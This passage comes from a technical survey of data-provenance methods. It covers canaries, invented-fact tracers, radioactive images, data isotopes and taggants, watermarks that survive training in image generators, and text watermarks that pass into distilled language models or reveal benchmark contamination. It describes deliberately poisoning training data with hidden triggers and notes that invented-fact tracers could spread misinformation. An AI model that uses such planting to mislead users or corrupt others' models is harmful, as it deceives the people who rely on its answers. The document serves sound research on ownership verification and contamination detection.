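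Timing mattered about as much. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was constant, canaries in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68, compared with 13.29 for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Exposure also depended on whether the code was already in the prompt during training. If it was, the model learned to copy it, and exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. Exposure reached its maximum after only 16 appearances when the code was hidden in the prompt.

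None of this raises the false positive rate of a rank test, but it makes the detection rate hard to predict, because how easily an owner's canary can be detected may depend on what other people planted in the same data and on when the canary appeared in training.

The problem is more serious for developers who use canaries to judge how well a model memorizes real records. A customer's address may appear once, early in training, with nothing similar around it. A canary that appears once among thousands of others in the same format could overstate the risk to that address, and one whose secret is in the prompt could understate it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such tests with different timing, neighbours and prompts. They tested only fine-tuning, so the size of these effects in pretraining is unknown.

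### When a model repeats an invented fact

Heritage Pie does little harm because it is a food, but the procedure that produced it controls the subject only loosely. Cui and colleagues draw the subject from a list of categories that includes food, clothing and buildings, but also medical instruments, intoxicants, law and weapons. They read 200 of the generated documents and found no harmful content, but the concern they describe is sensitive, private or offensive text, so a polite description of a surgical instrument that doesn't exist would pass.

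Some of Weinberg's examples are riskier than an invented dessert. One canary calls "lattice-based attribution" the gold standard in a field of computer security. Someone choosing security software might ask a chatbot about this and have no reason to doubt the answer.

An invented fact can also become more harmful over time. Owners usually hide the text from human visitors, so nobody reading the page will notice the error and correct it. Once a model repeats the invented fact, people may quote the answer on their own pages, and later models may train on those pages. The owner can delete the original text but not these copies, which also make the tracer weaker evidence that a later model trained on the owner's documents.

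Developers have good reason to look for such text whatever they think of copyright. Shilov and colleagues warn that the same technique could plant deliberate misinformation. To a developer, the two look alike because both are coherent false statements spread over many documents. A filter that protects users from misinformation would probably also remove harmless tracers such as Heritage Pie.

An owner who can get a model's token probabilities has little reason to risk planting an invented fact, because a random string can give equally strong evidence without misleading anyone. An invented fact is worth considering only if the model returns answers without probabilities. Even then, the owner should take the fact down after the test and say publicly that it was invented.

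## Image marks that survive training (radioactive data)

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, sometimes with a probability for every possible label. It can't output a random string or a description of an invented dessert, so the owner of a photo collection needs a mark that changes how a classifier trained on the photos assigns labels.

In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each class of training images its own mark, and called the marked images radioactive. A pattern that appears only on cats helps a classifier recognise cats, so the classifier will learn it. It won't learn an ordinary watermark, which is as common on cats as on dogs and so doesn't help tell them apart.

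### Shifting images in a secret direction

A typical classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a last layer. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of d numbers, its features, which define a point in d-dimensional space. For ResNet-18, a small network popular at the time, d is 512. The last layer has a weight vector of d numbers for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the features. Training pulls the vector for "cat" towards the features of cat pictures. If someone shifts all those features slightly in one direction, the vector will lean that way too.

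The method has five steps:

1. The owner draws a random direction u for each class and keeps it secret.
2. Using an existing classifier, the owner adjusts the pixels of the chosen images so that their features move along the direction for their class. The method limits the changes to the pixels and simulates random cropping, so that the shift survives it. The labels stay correct.
3. Someone else trains a new network on the images.
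4. The owner gets the new network's weights. Its features won't match those of the owner's classifier, since two networks can learn similar features in a different order or on a different scale. The owner therefore runs unmarked images through both, fits a linear map between the two sets of features, and uses it to translate the new weight vectors into the old feature space.
5. For each class, the owner measures the cosine between the translated vector and u. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

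The marks are only a small part of what the classifier learns. In a simplified experiment that marked half of the images and retrained only the last layer, the weight vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with those of a classifier trained on unmarked images.

### How large a cosine chance can produce

In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the developer didn't train on the marked images, the weight vectors are independent of u, which the owner drew at random. The cosine then has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and its square follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution. The p-value of a positive cosine τ is

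p = ½ × [1 − I(τ²)],

where I(x) is the probability that a variable with this Beta distribution is at most x. The paper by Sablayrolles and colleagues prints the p-value as I(τ²), but that is the probability of a cosine between −τ and τ, which grows as the mark gets stronger. Their reported p-values shrink as the share of marked images grows, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula.

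With d = 512, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. For that cosine, the correct formula gives a p-value of about 2.5 in a million, whereas the printed formula would give 99.9995%.

The owner then combines the classes by Fisher's method. If k tests are independent and the null hypothesis is true, the sum

Z = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

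follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability of a sum at least that large. The tests are independent because the owner drew each direction separately. Many weak results can add up to a strong one. A cosine of 0.023 has a p-value of about 0.3, which is no evidence at all, but if each of 1,000 classes had that cosine, the combined p-value would be about two in a billion.

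As with a planted random number, the false positive rate depends only on the owner's random draw, so the owner doesn't need to know anything about the developer's other data. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested two public models that had not trained on marked images and got p-values of 15% and 51%. Neither result suggests training on marked images, as expected, but two models are far too few to measure a false positive rate.

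### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the images marked, the p-value for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch was about one in 10,000. This result depended on random cropping, a common way of adding variety during training. With a fixed central crop, the p-value was 0.22 with 1% of the images marked and 0.02 with 2%, and strong evidence required marking 5%. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that the network learns the shift more strongly with random crops because the marked images look more varied but still share the same shift.

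The marks also carried over to networks with other designs, even though the owner had used a ResNet-18 to make them:

| Network tested | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10^-6.9 | 10^-12.3 | 10^-50 | 10^-131 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10^-5.4 | 10^-11.6 | 10^-41 | 10^-138 |
| VGG-16 | 10^-2.1 | 10^-4.5 | 10^-13 | 10^-33 |
| Student distilled from a marked ResNet-18 | 10^-1.6 | 10^-3.1 | 10^-13.6 | 10^-34 |

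With 1% of the images marked, the p-value for VGG-16 was 0.007, so an owner can't count on a p-value of 0.0001 for every network design. The test was also weaker when the classifier used to make the marks had been trained on a different kind of data. When an ImageNet classifier was used to mark 10% of the images in Places205, a collection of pictures of places, the p-value was 0.0005.

With 1% of the images marked, accuracy hardly changed, but with 2% marked, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained from scratch fell by 0.7 percentage points.

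The last row of the table is for an owner who can't see the suspect model's weights but can get its full output probabilities. The owner trains a student model to imitate those outputs, then tests the student's weights. This worked when at least 2% of the original images were marked. Because the mark can pass to the student, a developer can also end up with a marked model by distilling someone else's, without ever having had the images.

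A simpler black-box test compares the suspect model's loss on marked and unmarked versions of images. A lower loss on the marked versions suggests that the model trained on them. Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect marks this way only when about 20% or more of the training images carried them. With smaller shares, the model did better on the unmarked versions. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, a 2022 reproduction, found that the black-box test worked in all the settings it tried. The test on the weights did not, though it could be improved, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better result.

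Sablayrolles and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept for cases where the developer trains as usual. They expect that a developer who analysed the images' features for a common shift would probably find the secret directions.

### Marking a single person's photos

Radioactive data suits someone who publishes a whole dataset and knows its classes. A user who posts selfies controls only a tiny share of what a face-recognition company collects, and doesn't know the company's other labels. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this case. The user faintly blends an unrelated picture, the mark, into some of their photos. If the company gives all the user's photos the same label, the model learns to associate the mark with that label.

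To test for this, the user takes 250 images of other people and makes two copies of each, one with the mark and one with a similar picture that the user never published. The user submits both copies to the model and compares the probabilities it gives to the user's own label. A paired t-test checks whether the mark raises this probability more than the unused picture does. The user repeats the test five times with new samples and accuses the company only if most rounds have a p-value below 10%.

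When up to 100 ImageNet classes were marked by altering a tenth of the images in each, the test detected 96% of marks, with a reported false positive rate of 2%. On models trained through Google's commercial Vertex AI service, it detected 89% of marks when 20 classes were marked, with 7% false positives. Objects in the photographs could also serve as marks to some extent. Sunglasses were detected 90% of the time at a much laxer threshold, but a bandana was never detected.

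These false positive rates probably understate the risk of a false accusation. Wenger and colleagues measured them by swapping the two pictures, which shows how often the unused picture beats the real mark on a model that has learned the real mark. The relevant rate is how often the real mark would beat the unused picture on a model that never trained on the mark. Two arbitrary pictures seldom change a label's probability by exactly the same amount, so with enough test images the t-test will find a difference between almost any pair, and the user's mark would win in about half of those pairs. A user can avoid this problem by drawing the mark at random from 100 similar pictures and ranking it against the other 99 on the suspect model.

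The marks are also easy to see, because the blended picture makes up 40% of the affected pixels in most experiments. Wenger and colleagues argue that people who care about privacy will accept visible marks, but a photographer who sells pictures probably wouldn't.

### Random keys with random labels

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) returns to a random draw as the basis for a black-box test. The owner generates several secret keys, each an image of pure noise paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes. A model that didn't train on the marked data should match the owner's labels only by chance.

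The owner keeps the keys private and, for each key, slightly changes some ordinary images that already have its label, so that training on them moves a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on that key would. After a model comes out, the owner submits each key to it and checks whether the key's label is among the model's top ten answers. With 1,000 classes, this happens by chance 1% of the time, so the number of chance hits among ten keys follows a binomial distribution.

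In the best case, the owner and the developer used the same type of network and the same training recipe, and the owner changed 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 images. On average, 87.5% of the key labels were in the top ten, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images was unchanged. Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 10^-60, but they combined four training runs using Fisher's method. The runs share the same keys, so their results aren't independent, and a real owner would have only one suspect model. Nine hits out of ten on one model give a p-value of about 10^-17.

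Even that figure is slightly too low, because the owner made 20 keys and kept the ten that worked best on their own model. This selection may favour keys with labels that any model would be likely to predict. To allow for this, the owner can calculate the chance of nine hits among all 20 keys, which is still only about 1.5 in 10 trillion.

The method is much weaker when the owner guesses wrong about the developer's training. When the developer used a different recipe for cropping and altering images, the share of hits fell to between 15% and 33%. When the owner prepared the marks with a ResNet-18 and the developer trained a vision transformer, a network with a very different design, at most one key in ten was a hit on average. A single hit among ten has a p-value of nearly 10%, so the owner would learn almost nothing. The method also changes images more than radioactive data does, and some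 of the changes leave a faint texture like film grain.

The same idea works for sound. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025) detected training on two audio datasets with high confidence by changing only 1% of the recordings, again using only the model's top answers.

### Image generators

Most research since 2025 is on image generators. A generator learns to produce pictures like those in its training data, so a watermark in those pictures may reappear in its outputs even though it is unrelated to any label. The auditor can collect outputs and run the ordinary watermark detector on them. The studies below usually report the share of outputs that the detector flags when it is set to flag 1% of unmarked images. A result of 1% means that the watermark did not reappear in the outputs.

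In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained one image generator on watermarked images produced by another. How often the detector found the watermark in the second generator's outputs depended on the type of generator. It flagged about 80% of outputs from a small diffusion model that works directly on pixels, but about 1% from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with each of three watermarks, even after 800 passes of training on a single marked image.

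Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, compresses each image into a smaller representation and learns to remove noise from that. Compression alone removed another watermark, which consisted of fine detail. The other three survived compression, so Meintz and colleagues conclude that they disappeared while the model was learning to remove noise.

They had more success with autoregressive generators, which build an image from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds text. Their own watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two groups at each step and nudges the generator towards one of them, as some text watermarks do. When they trained a second generator of the same type on 40,000 marked images, the detector flagged 29% to 38% of its outputs. The mark did not pass between two different types of autoregressive generator.

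The detector has to turn a finished image back into tokens, and this doesn't recover all the original ones. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem is much worse for Infinity, a generator with an enormous vocabulary. Only about 2% of its tokens come back unchanged, but 77% of the individual bits that make up the tokens do, so BitMark nudges the bits. The detector flagged 99.7% of the outputs of a second Infinity model fine-tuned on only 1,000 marked images, and 98.9% of the outputs of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, fine-tuned the same way. Latent diffusion therefore doesn't erase every mark. Kerner and colleagues attribute BitMark's survival to its changing both the coarse structure and the fine detail of an image.

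A diffusion model's watermark can also pass to other models trained on its images. A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) mixes a fixed secret pattern into that noise and trains a small detector to recognise the pattern's effect on the finished picture. The researchers marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 this way and trained other generators on them. The detector flagged 52% of outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights, and 77% after full fine-tuning. It flagged 97% of outputs from SANA, which belongs to another model family.

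One of the watermarks that failed in the experiments of Meintz and colleagues is also placed in the starting noise, but its detector has to reconstruct that noise from the picture. A second generator trained on its pictures starts from fresh noise without the pattern, so there may be little to reconstruct. The SERUM detector looks for the pattern's effect on the picture itself, which a second generator can imitate. This may explain much of the difference in results, though the two studies also used different generators.

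These percentages are rates per image, but an auditor needs to decide whether a model was trained on the marked images. The outputs of one generator are not independent evidence. If a generator that was not trained on the marked images happens to favour the same patterns as the secret key, all its outputs will lean towards that key. A 30% detection rate, which would flag about 30 of 100 outputs instead of one, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The auditor can guard against this by scoring the same outputs with many unused keys and seeing where the real key ranks.

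### Marking photographs against generators

The owner of existing photographs or paintings has to add the mark to the finished images. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of doing this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using celebrity faces, Pokémon pictures and paintings. DiffusionShield's accuracy was close to 100% throughout, while SIREN's stayed between 50% and 58%, where 50% is chance. The accuracy of the other two varied widely with the pictures and the type of fine-tuning. When only part of the training set was marked, DiffusionShield was again the only method that worked well. Wang and colleagues also showed that a developer can remove such marks before training without spoiling the result.

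The marks harmed image quality in this comparison. For one type of fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures, a standard measure of how far the generated images differ from real ones rose from 127 to between 201 and 304, depending on the method. An owner also can't tell from the accuracy how often the detector would flag a generator that had never trained on the marked pictures.

Some newer marks also carry a message. *HMARK* (2025) encodes a string of bits in an image's high-level features, and its detector recovered 95% of the bits from the outputs of a generator fine-tuned on marked images. An owner could give each licensed customer a copy of a collection marked with a different message, and later work out whose copy was used to train a generator.

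## Watermarked text that marks the models trained on it

Some image watermarks that survive training use a secret key to influence which tokens a generator chooses, and the same method works for text. A language model often has several suitable words to choose from, and its provider can use a key to influence which one it writes. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it. Providers do this mainly to identify AI-written text. A model trained on enough of this text also starts to make the same choices, so the watermark can work as a tracer.

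### Two ways to steer word choice with a key

One method favours the tokens on a list, called a green list. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used it in most of the experiments in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the key with the two preceding tokens and uses the result to pick a quarter of the vocabulary at random for the list. It then adds 3 to the model's raw score for each listed token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a listed token by about 20. This raises a combined probability of 25% for the listed tokens to 87%, but when the next word is almost certain and they have only 1%, it raises that to 17%. The watermark is therefore stronger in text where many words would fit than where only one would.

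To test a text, the provider recreates the list for each position and counts how many tokens are on the list for their position. In unmarked text, about a quarter of tokens are on the list by chance. With these settings, about 100 tokens of watermarked text are enough for a p-value of one in a million.

The other method leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random numbers used to choose words from them. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the AI company Mistral's December 2026 description of its own watermark, compares this to coin tosses. A secret number generates a series of heads and tails that looks fair to everyone else, but whoever knows the number can recreate it. A fair coin has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 tosses in a row from that series.

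The Gumbel method applies this to words. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. Suppose that after "The weather today is cold and", the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5 and "overcast" 0.3. If R is 0.6 for "grey" and 0.9 for "overcast", then R^(1/p) is 0.36 for "grey" and 0.70 for "overcast", so "overcast" ranks above "grey". An improbable word can be picked only if its R is very close to 1. Averaged over all possible keys, the model picks each word with exactly probability p.

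The detector recomputes R for each token in a text, gives the token a score of −ln(1 − R), and adds up the scores. The average score is 1 in unmarked text and higher in watermarked text, because the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. In the example, "overcast" scores 2.3.

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, chooses each word by a tournament instead. The program draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. The key and the preceding tokens give each word a random bit for each round. Candidates meet in pairs, and one with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0. In slides by Raschka (2026), "grey" has the bits 1, 0, 1. A rival with the bits 0, 1, 0 would lose to "grey" if they met in the first round but win if they met in the second. The detector checks whether the words in a text have more 1s than expected by chance.

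### How a student picks up the pattern

A student learns how often each token follows the ones before it. With a favoured-word list, the two preceding tokens determine which tokens are on the list. The favoured tokens therefore follow that pair more often than they otherwise would throughout the teacher's text, and the student learns to prefer them.

A student can learn the watermarks of the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text even though these methods don't change the probabilities on average. The average is over all possible keys, and a provider may use the same key for a long time. With that key, "cold and" might lead to "overcast" far more than 30% of the time, and a student trained on the text will copy this frequency like any other. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) confirmed that students can learn several kinds of watermark, but found that low-distortion ones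 take many more examples.

The student can learn only the combinations it sees often enough. It can't work out a key's preferences after "warm and" from those after "cold and", because the two lists are unrelated. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that students inherited the pattern most strongly after sequences common in the training data, and hardly at all after rare ones.

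A watermark is much easier to detect in a student when its window, the run of preceding tokens combined with the key, is short. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on text watermarked with a favoured-word list and tested 30,000 tokens of their answers. The p-value was about 10^-44 with a window of one token, 10^-10 with two and 0.04 with four. The watermark in the teacher's own text was about equally easy to detect at all three lengths, so a provider's watermark could identify text well but leave little trace in a student.

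### The radioactivity test

In their 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues simulated a developer who fine-tunes a model on a competitor's answers. The teacher model, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the pairs were watermarked.

If the auditor can see the student's predictions, the test works as follows:

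1. Feed watermarked text from the teacher into the student.
2. At each position, note the token that the student considers most probable.
3. Use the key and the preceding tokens in the text to check whether the predicted token is on the favoured list.
4. Compare the number of favoured predictions with the number expected by chance.

This is more sensitive than testing the student's own writing, because every position repeats a context in which the watermark influenced the teacher. If the auditor can see only the student's answers, they prompt it with instructions written by the teacher and score the replies. To reduce noise, they count only tokens that follow a sequence found in the teacher's watermarked text. This test took about 10,000 queries.

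The results also depended on whether the provider had kept the answers that the developer trained on:

| Access to the student | Provider has the training answers | Provider has only similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token predictions | p below 10^-30 with 1% marked data | p below 10^-5 with 5% marked data |
| Answers only | p below 10^-10 with 1% marked data | p below 10^-5 with about 10% marked data |

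The last column is more realistic because a developer may collect answers through many accounts. Partial records still help. With 5% marked data and access to predictions, the p-value fell below 10^-30 when a tenth of the text the provider tested had been in the training data.

Sander and colleagues got these figures by repeatedly testing one student per mixture and averaging the exponents of the p-values, so the figures don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights made the evidence much weaker, raising the p-value from about 10^-32 to 10^-11. In another experiment, students trained on English text had a strong mark in English but a much weaker one in other languages, where they used few of the same token sequences.

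### Why repeats and copied words don't count

Suppose that an auditor scores 10,000 different combinations of a token and the two before it. With a quarter of the vocabulary on each list, about 2,500 tokens should be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 43.3. If the auditor finds 2,650, the result is

z = (2,650 − 2,500)/43.3 ≈ 3.5

standard deviations above chance, for a p-value of about one in 3,700.

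Now suppose that each combination occurs four times in the student's answers and the auditor counts all of them. There are now 10,600 favoured tokens out of 40,000, so z rises to about 6.9 and the p-value drops to about two in a trillion. This extra certainty is spurious because the key fixes whether a given token is on the list after a given pair of tokens. Repeats of the same combination therefore add no evidence, just as writing down the result of one coin toss four times would add none.

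Repetition can make a model appear to have trained on watermarked text when it hasn't. Every model has stock phrases, and if the key happens to favour a few of them, thousands of repetitions could look like a strong watermark. The auditor must therefore score each combination only once.

Words copied from the prompt can cause false positives. The auditor's prompts come from the watermarked teacher, so they contain many favoured tokens, and any model that repeats part of a question in its answer will repeat those tokens, whatever it was trained on. If the auditor has access to the model's predictions, the same problem arises when the model predicts that a phrase from earlier in the text will recur. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any token if the sequence before it has already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the text.

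They checked these rules on a student that had not trained on watermarked data, for which a valid p-value should average 0.5. When they excluded copied words, the average was 0.46 using predictions and 0.42 using answers. When they scored each combination once but allowed copied words, the averages were 0.053 using predictions and less than 10^-30 using answers. An auditor who used answers and forgot to exclude copied words would therefore have wrongly concluded, with apparent certainty, that the student had trained on watermarked data.

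### Reasoning traces

Developers now often distill reasoning traces, in which a teacher model works through a problem step by step. Much of a mathematical argument must be worded exactly, which could leave less room for a watermark. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested this with the Gumbel method, SynthID-Text and TextSeal, their own variant of the Gumbel method. With a single key, the Gumbel method always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

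The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems with each watermark and without one. The researchers kept only correct, complete solutions to problems that the student, a small open model called Qwen2.5-3B, couldn't already solve. This left about 2,000 to 2,400 solutions per group, and they fine-tuned the student on each group.

All three watermarks passed to the student, even though each used a window of three tokens. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10^-84 when the test weighted every token equally, and 10^-110 when it gave more weight to places where several words were plausible. With equal amounts of training data, the plain Gumbel method left the strongest trace.

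The watermarks also did no visible harm. The student's score on school maths problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80% in every group, including the one without a watermark. When people compared 6,000 pairs of ordinary answers, one with TextSeal and one without, 79% of the comparisons were ties and the rest split almost evenly.

These p-values come from a best case, in which all the training data carried the watermark and the auditor had the student's weights and the exact traces used to train it. Pan and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in a harder setting, using only a student's answers to unrelated prompts. With a window of just two tokens, they found no significant trace in a million tokens (median p-value 0.58).

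That result may understate the transfer, however. An otherwise similar student without the watermark had a median p-value of 0.99 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that the key happened to disfavour this model's usual words. The watermarked student scored about two standard deviations higher than that one. This is weak evidence, but it shows why an auditor should also score a model with other keys.

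### Comparing the key with decoys

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a comparison to test a suspected student from its answers alone. The provider has its teacher answer the same prompts under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. The test checks whether the suspect's answers resemble the text written with the real key more than the text written with any decoy.

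Counting favoured words would miss most of the resemblance, so Chang and colleagues measure it with a probe, a small model that has not trained on the teacher's watermarked text. For each text, they calculate how the probe's weights would have to change to make that text more probable. They average these changes over many texts to get one direction for the suspect and one for each key. Most of what these directions have in common comes from the subject and format of the answers, so the researchers remove the 100 main directions in which the answers of 43 ordinary models vary. They then rank the keys by how closely what is left of each key's direction matches what is left of the suspect's.

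This is another rank test, with keys in place of planted numbers, so 1,000 keys can't give a p-value below one in 1,000. Preparing them took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor. A p-value of one in a million would require a million keys and about 450,000 hours.

Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students from 24 different starting models for each window length, using mathematical reasoning traces marked with TextSeal. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rates were:

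| Window | Comparison with decoy keys | 2024 answers-only test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1% |

The older test did much worse here than in the 2024 experiments, probably because these students trained on only 1,900 traces, whose wording had less freedom to vary.

Most of the students that escaped detection had also failed to learn much mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that a developer can avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. In their own results, however, students based on Qwen3-8B-Base with a window of three tokens solved 87% of the school maths problems, yet the test caught only 24% of those students.

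The method has other limits that matter in a real dispute. With a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the watermark, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when at least 75% of them did. The provider also has to guess what the student learned from its answers in order to choose suitable test prompts. In one comparison, the test detected 83% of students when the prompts came from the same collection of maths problems as the training traces, 10% when they were school maths problems, and 1% when they were general conversation.

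After later reinforcement learning on other tasks, at least 93% of students were still detectable, but after further fine-tuning on unmarked text, the rate fell to between 1% and 4%. A test with access to the weights still detected at least 95% of these fine-tuned students, but it used the developer's own training traces, which the provider may not have.

The rank test's guarantee on false positives holds only on average over randomly drawn keys, but a provider has one key and may use it to test many suspect models. Chang and colleagues tried each of their 1,000 keys on the answers of unrelated models, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The median key gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, and the worst about 26%. With this many keys, chance alone would seldom produce a worst rate above 13.5%. A provider should therefore measure its own key's false positive rate on unrelated models before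 accusing anyone.

### Watermarked benchmarks

A benchmark maker can use the same kind of watermark to find contamination. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model reword the questions of three benchmarks using a favoured-word list. An unfinished sentence about what determines an object's acceleration became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens were favoured, compared with about half by chance.

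STAMP also uses watermarked rewordings, but it compares the published version of each question with private ones. The 2025 method needs no private versions. The auditor feeds the published questions into the suspect model and counts how many of its predictions are on the favoured lists. A developer can run this test on its own model and report the result without releasing the weights.

To see how the result relates to cheating, the researchers trained models with one billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They added the three benchmarks to the training data up to 16 times. The table gives the p-values, with the gain in the benchmark score in percentage points:

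| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | below 10^-12 (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10^-12 (+18.2) | below 10^-12 (+24.9) | below 10^-12 (+23.5) |

Four copies of all three benchmarks made up about 0.02% of the training data. An auditor who can score many tokens can detect a slight preference. In one test on ARC-Easy after 16 copies, 53% of the predictions were favoured, compared with 50% by chance. Over 47,000 different combinations, that is 13 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 10^-39.

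The researchers argue that the test in effect measures cheating. On MMLU, models of three sizes that had each gained about six points all had p-values near 10^-5. But p-values track score gains only within one benchmark. After eight copies, scores on all three benchmarks had risen by about ten points, while the p-values differed by a factor of more than ten million, mainly because MMLU has far more text to score than ARC-Challenge. The paper also wrongly describes the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, since that probability also depends on how common contamination is.

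Models scored about the same on most of the reworded benchmarks, but some questions stopped making sense after rewording. A larger model repaired some of these questions, mostly in mathematics. The test can miss a developer who trains a model to produce only the answers, because the watermark is in the questions.

### Watermarks in commercial models

Google was the first to use the SynthID-Text watermark commercially, in its Gemini chatbots. The software library described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* lets others add the watermark to text from open models, but whoever runs an open model can leave it off.

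Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. In July, Anthropic and about 190 others had signed a code of practice on how to do this. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it by region. It covers models launched since 2 August, and Anthropic has since added it to many older models, which are listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations can apply to use the detector.

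Anthropic presents the watermark as a way to identify text, not as a test for distillation. Its explanation says that the key can only be used to estimate "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that a press release might get an AI signature merely because someone asked Claude to tidy it up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a watermark, but that a translation will carry one because Claude chooses every word.

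This doesn't rule out using the watermark as a tracer, and Chang and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing use of output watermarks. It is hard to predict how well it would work. SynthID-Text left a clear trace in the TextSeal experiment, but the strength of the trace depends on the window, and Anthropic says only that the key works with "a few words that come before". Code and factual statements also carry less of the watermark, so a student model trained mainly on Claude's code might inherit little of it.

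Meta's researchers openly present TextSeal as protection against distillation and have released the code. Mistral's method is based on Gumbel sampling and picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. With 256-token answers and a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector found 91% to 95% of watermarked texts. This result is for detecting the watermark in the text itself, not in a student model trained on that text.

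### When much of the web carries a watermark

People post AI-written text on public websites, and a watermark stays in the text when they copy and paste it. A developer who trains on a web crawl will therefore train on text with Claude's or Gemini's watermark, even without using either model. The null hypothesis, that a model was not trained on text watermarked with a certain key, may soon be false for almost every new model. A small p-value would then be correct but unsurprising, and the auditor would need to know how much watermarked text the model had trained on.

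A rough calculation shows how much the share of watermarked training text matters. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in watermarked text are favoured, compared with 25% elsewhere, and that a student reproduces the overall frequencies perfectly. If 5% of its training text is watermarked, 26.75% of its tokens will be favoured, and an auditor needs about 5,500 different combinations to find a difference of three standard deviations. If only 0.1% is watermarked, 25.035% of its tokens will be favoured, and the auditor needs about 14 million. Real students copy frequencies less faithfully, so auditors would need more combinations than this, but a mark from scattered web pages should be much harder to find than one from a large set of distilled answers.

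A strong trace would still not prove that the developer had queried the teacher, because the developer may have fine-tuned on a large collection of the teacher's answers that someone else had published. A trace can also be strong when only a tiny share of the data is watermarked. In the benchmark experiment, the trace was strong at a share of only 0.02%, because the model had seen the same questions several times and the auditor had the exact text. A widely copied web page could have a similar effect.

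None of the experiments above trained a model on a real web crawl containing several providers' watermarks, so nobody knows how strong a mark a typical new model would have. Pan and colleagues also report that the marks of different teachers can interfere with one another in a single student. An investigator could compare a suspect model with other models trained on web data from the same period. If they have the same mark about as strongly, the suspect's mark more likely came from public pages. Watermarks may also help a provider clean its own training data, since it can use its key to find and remove its models' earlier output.

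### Rewritten training data

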